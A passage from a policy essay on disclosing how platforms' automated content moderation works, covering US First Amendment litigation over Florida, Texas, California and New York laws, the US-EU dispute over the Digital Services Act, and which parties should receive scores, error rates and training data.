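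Others have tried to make disclosure more useful. In *Towards platform observability* (2020), Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann proposed "observability", meaning continuing, structured access for people able to analyse a platform's behaviour. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a tool that lets an AI assistant search the DSA reports and cite the relevant pages. This makes the long reports easier to use, but it can't make up for tests that the auditors didn't run.

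The formality objection is strongest against disclosures that don't oblige anyone to act. In the Colombian cartoon case, counting successful appeals for each banned image would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on a high count. Declared error targets would create a similar obligation, because missing one would require an explanation.

### What US courts allow a government to demand

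In the United States, platforms can also object to mandatory disclosure on constitutional grounds, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts apply a more lenient test, set by the Supreme Court in *Zauderer* (1985), when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

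Florida and Texas each passed a law in 2021 that restricted what large platforms could remove and made them explain removals. Florida's law required platforms to give a detailed explanation to every user whose content they barred, according to FlaglerLive. In 2022, a federal appeals court found this duty probably unconstitutional. It noted that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in three months and that users could claim up to $100,000 in damages. If YouTube had failed to send a proper notice for one comment in a million, the claims could have exceeded $100 million. Another appeals court upheld Texas's version of the duty.

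In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. It also held that platforms make protected expressive choices when they apply their own standards to a feed. It left the lower courts to decide whether requiring platforms to explain removals unduly burdens expression.

The Florida case is also unresolved. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida declined to decide it without a trial (*Order Denying Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge thought the provisions that the appeals court had rejected, including the duty to explain, were unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications. But striking them down entirely requires comparing those applications with the legitimate ones, and the facts were still in dispute. NetChoice and CCIA, the trade associations challenging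 the law, had not sought summary judgment against the duty to publish moderation standards, which the appeals court had accepted.

Florida also argued that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms, not people, choose what users see. In the order, the judge replied that people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. How a platform uses the technology could still affect how much regulation the Constitution permits. The judge's reply makes it awkward for a company to defend its removals as editorial judgement while claiming that nobody can explain them. The judge also said that a decision made entirely by a pre-programmed algorithm would be hard to call inconsistent. That is doubtful for a classifier, which may remove an Arabic clip and keep a German one even though the same written rule protects both.

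The Texas case is also back in a trial court, which, according to CCIA (2025), must still decide whether a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* lists the case as ongoing. The law applies only to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. This spares small services, but press and civil-liberties groups objected, in a brief described by Media Coalition, that Texas had singled out a small group of websites. They accepted that some reporting duties may be constitutional.

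In Europe, platforms already file billions of entries in the Transparency Database, which weakens the argument that explaining removals is impossible at scale. However, the DSA exempts spam and sets no sum in damages comparable to Florida's. Mekić recovered only $1.87 from X. Florida's duty to explain removals may have been oppressive more because of the penalty for mistakes than because of the work of explaining.

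Reporting laws may also violate the First Amendment. California's AB 587 required large platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, according to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The trial court accepted this as factual commercial disclosure. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held instead that the state was making companies express views on contested subjects, and that requiring the category reports probably violated the First Amendment. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce those requirements.

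X then challenged New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, arguing that it was identical to California's law in all material respects, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025). District Judge John Cronan dismissed the lawsuit on 26 August 2026. He considered the required information factual and reasonably related to helping people make informed choices about social media, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law* (2026). He compared X's moderation choices to Burger King's choice of menu, since every business uses judgement in deciding what to offer.

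A ruling on another New York law, which requires networks to have a policy on hateful conduct, points to a possible compromise. In June 2026, the state's highest court held that a network can comply without explicitly referring to the state's definition of hateful conduct and need not respond to users' reports (New York Appellate Digest, 2026). Mann and Polster expect this reading to save the law from the First Amendment challenge (*In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct Law*, 2026).

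Companies can disclose much of the information needed to measure errors without adopting a state's view of hate speech. A platform can report precision under its own rules and supply a random sample of removed posts for others to judge. The Ninth Circuit suggested that disclosing a sample without the company's reasons might be a less restrictive alternative. Europe's common reporting categories would be more vulnerable in an American court.

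### The dispute between Washington and Brussels

US officials have similarly objected to the DSA on free-speech grounds. In *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the law leads to censorship worldwide, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules everywhere and will tighten those rules to satisfy Europe. In August 2025, the State Department told its diplomats to lobby against the law. In December, after the fine on X, it barred five Europeans from the United States, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the two leaders of HateAid. The committee repeated its accusations in a second report in February 2026.

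The Commission rejects the charge of censorship, saying that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful posts and applies to every company serving EU users, wherever it is based. The public records partly support this, since platforms attribute most of their moderation to their own terms. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, calculates that two Chinese companies, AliExpress and Temu, received 86 percent of the €870 million in DSA fines. But both are marketplaces, so their fines are weak evidence of how regulators treat political speech.

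X was not fined for failing to remove posts, so the fine is a poor example of censorship. The American critics have a stronger argument about informal pressure. A regulator who can see thresholds and error rates could push a platform to remove more content without issuing an order, and the company might then present the change as its own policy. Regulators should therefore also disclose their requests for changes to moderation, after a delay if necessary.

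### Who should receive what

A recipient should get an item if they need it for their task and a less revealing version would not be enough. The two tables apply this test, and some entries go beyond what EU law now requires.

| Item | User | Appeal body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Yes, to know what to dispute | Yes, to check it against the post | Yes, without personal data, to reveal patterns |
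| Content | Yes, if she kept no copy and may lawfully possess it | Yes, because it cannot judge an unseen post | No, because publication would undo the removal |
| Score and threshold | No, because her appeal depends on the rule | Only for repeated errors, to help find the cause | No, while in use, because rule-breakers could adapt |
| Policy prompt | Only the rule and exceptions applied, which are enough for an appeal | Yes, to check that it includes the exceptions | Only its substance, because the wording may reveal detection methods |
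| Error rates | Yes, to judge how far to trust the software | Yes, to know where to look more closely | Yes, to hold the platform to account |
| Training data | No, because it contains other people's posts | No, because it rarely helps decide one case | Only a summary of sources and languages, to protect privacy |
| Model | No, because she does not need it to appeal | No, because it judges posts, not software | No, because competitors and rule-breakers could use it |

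| Item | Auditor | Vetted researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Yes, to compare it with the log | Yes, to study patterns | Yes, to enforce the duty to explain |
| Content | Yes, a random sample to judge again | Yes, a sample in a secure environment | Yes, a sample, or more for an investigation |
| Score and threshold | Yes, to trace errors | Yes, if the study needs them | Yes, to check whether a remedy worked |
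| Policy prompt | Yes, to compare it with the public rules | Yes, in confidence, to test its effect | Yes, to find unpublished rules |
| Error rates | Yes, with the labels, to recalculate them | Yes, with the method, to repeat the estimate | Yes, to compare them with a declared target |
| Training data | Yes, on site, if tests reveal an unexplained pattern | Only selected samples, to protect privacy | Only for an investigation that needs them |
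| Model | Yes, to run tests, with internals only if needed | Only to submit test posts, which limits leaks | Yes, to order tests, with internals only if needed |

Refusing to show the user the score is the most disputable of the refusals. A score of 0.86 against a threshold of 0.85 would show her that the decision was close, and she might reasonably want to point that out. But the score does not determine whether the removal was right. She would benefit more if the platform automatically sent close cases to a human reviewer. A court could still order fuller disclosure under the GDPR in a particular case.

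### A classifier for terrorist material

These answers are hardest to apply to terrorist material, because some rule-breakers are organised and a wrong removal can hide evidence of a war crime. If the platform removes anything that scores above 0.70 for terrorist propaganda, its software will remove the clip of the air strike, which scores 0.71.

The platform should tell the woman that the software treated her clip as propaganda, that no person watched it, and, if tests confirm this, that the flag on the wall led to the decision. She can then point to her caption and explain who filmed the footage. She does not need to know the 0.71 score or the 0.70 threshold. Telling her about the flag would reveal little to an armed group, which can expect its own flag to attract attention.

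Police investigations can justify delaying notice to a user whose content was removed. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content lets an authority that orders a removal forbid the platform to inform the user for up to six weeks, with one extension of the same length. This exception does not justify withholding notice when software removed the content without such an order.

The appeal body needs the clip, its caption and, if the software matched it to a banned film, the reason that film was added to the bank. The regulation requires platforms to preserve material for six months after removing it under an order or the special measures it imposes. That duty may not cover posts removed under a platform's own terms. Platforms should also keep those posts securely for at least the six months in which users can complain, or they may destroy the evidence before anyone reviews the decision.

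An auditor should receive the threshold and a random sample of removals, and should run both propaganda and documentary clips through the current software. A vetted researcher could analyse the same material in a secure environment, which also avoids distributing copies that may be illegal to possess.

The platform should publish precision by language immediately. If precision is 95 percent for German and 80 percent for Arabic, Arabic speakers learn that a fifth of the removals in their language are wrong, while propagandists learn little of use. Recall is more sensitive in this category, because a figure of 40 percent in one language would show propagandists where the software is weakest. The platform should report recall to the regulator immediately and publish it after a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that it has time to fix the weakness but cannot hide it indefinitely.

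### The EU's evaluation of the DSA

On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a call for evidence on whether the DSA has met its objectives. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, anyone can respond until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The announcement proposes no changes to the law. Its list of provisions to assess, which is not exhaustive, includes internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement but does not name audits, researcher access or the Transparency Database. Scott writes that the review will also consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement.

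The most useful change within the announced scope would be to require platforms to send the disputed post to the appeal body by a fixed deadline, or to confirm that the user's copy matches it. A platform that refused would have to give a reason that a regulator could check. Without amending the DSA, the Commission could define "fully automated" in its reporting rules and require auditors to re-review randomly selected removals. Requiring platforms to declare error targets would probably need an amendment, and reopening the law would also give platforms and the US government a chance to press for less disclosure.
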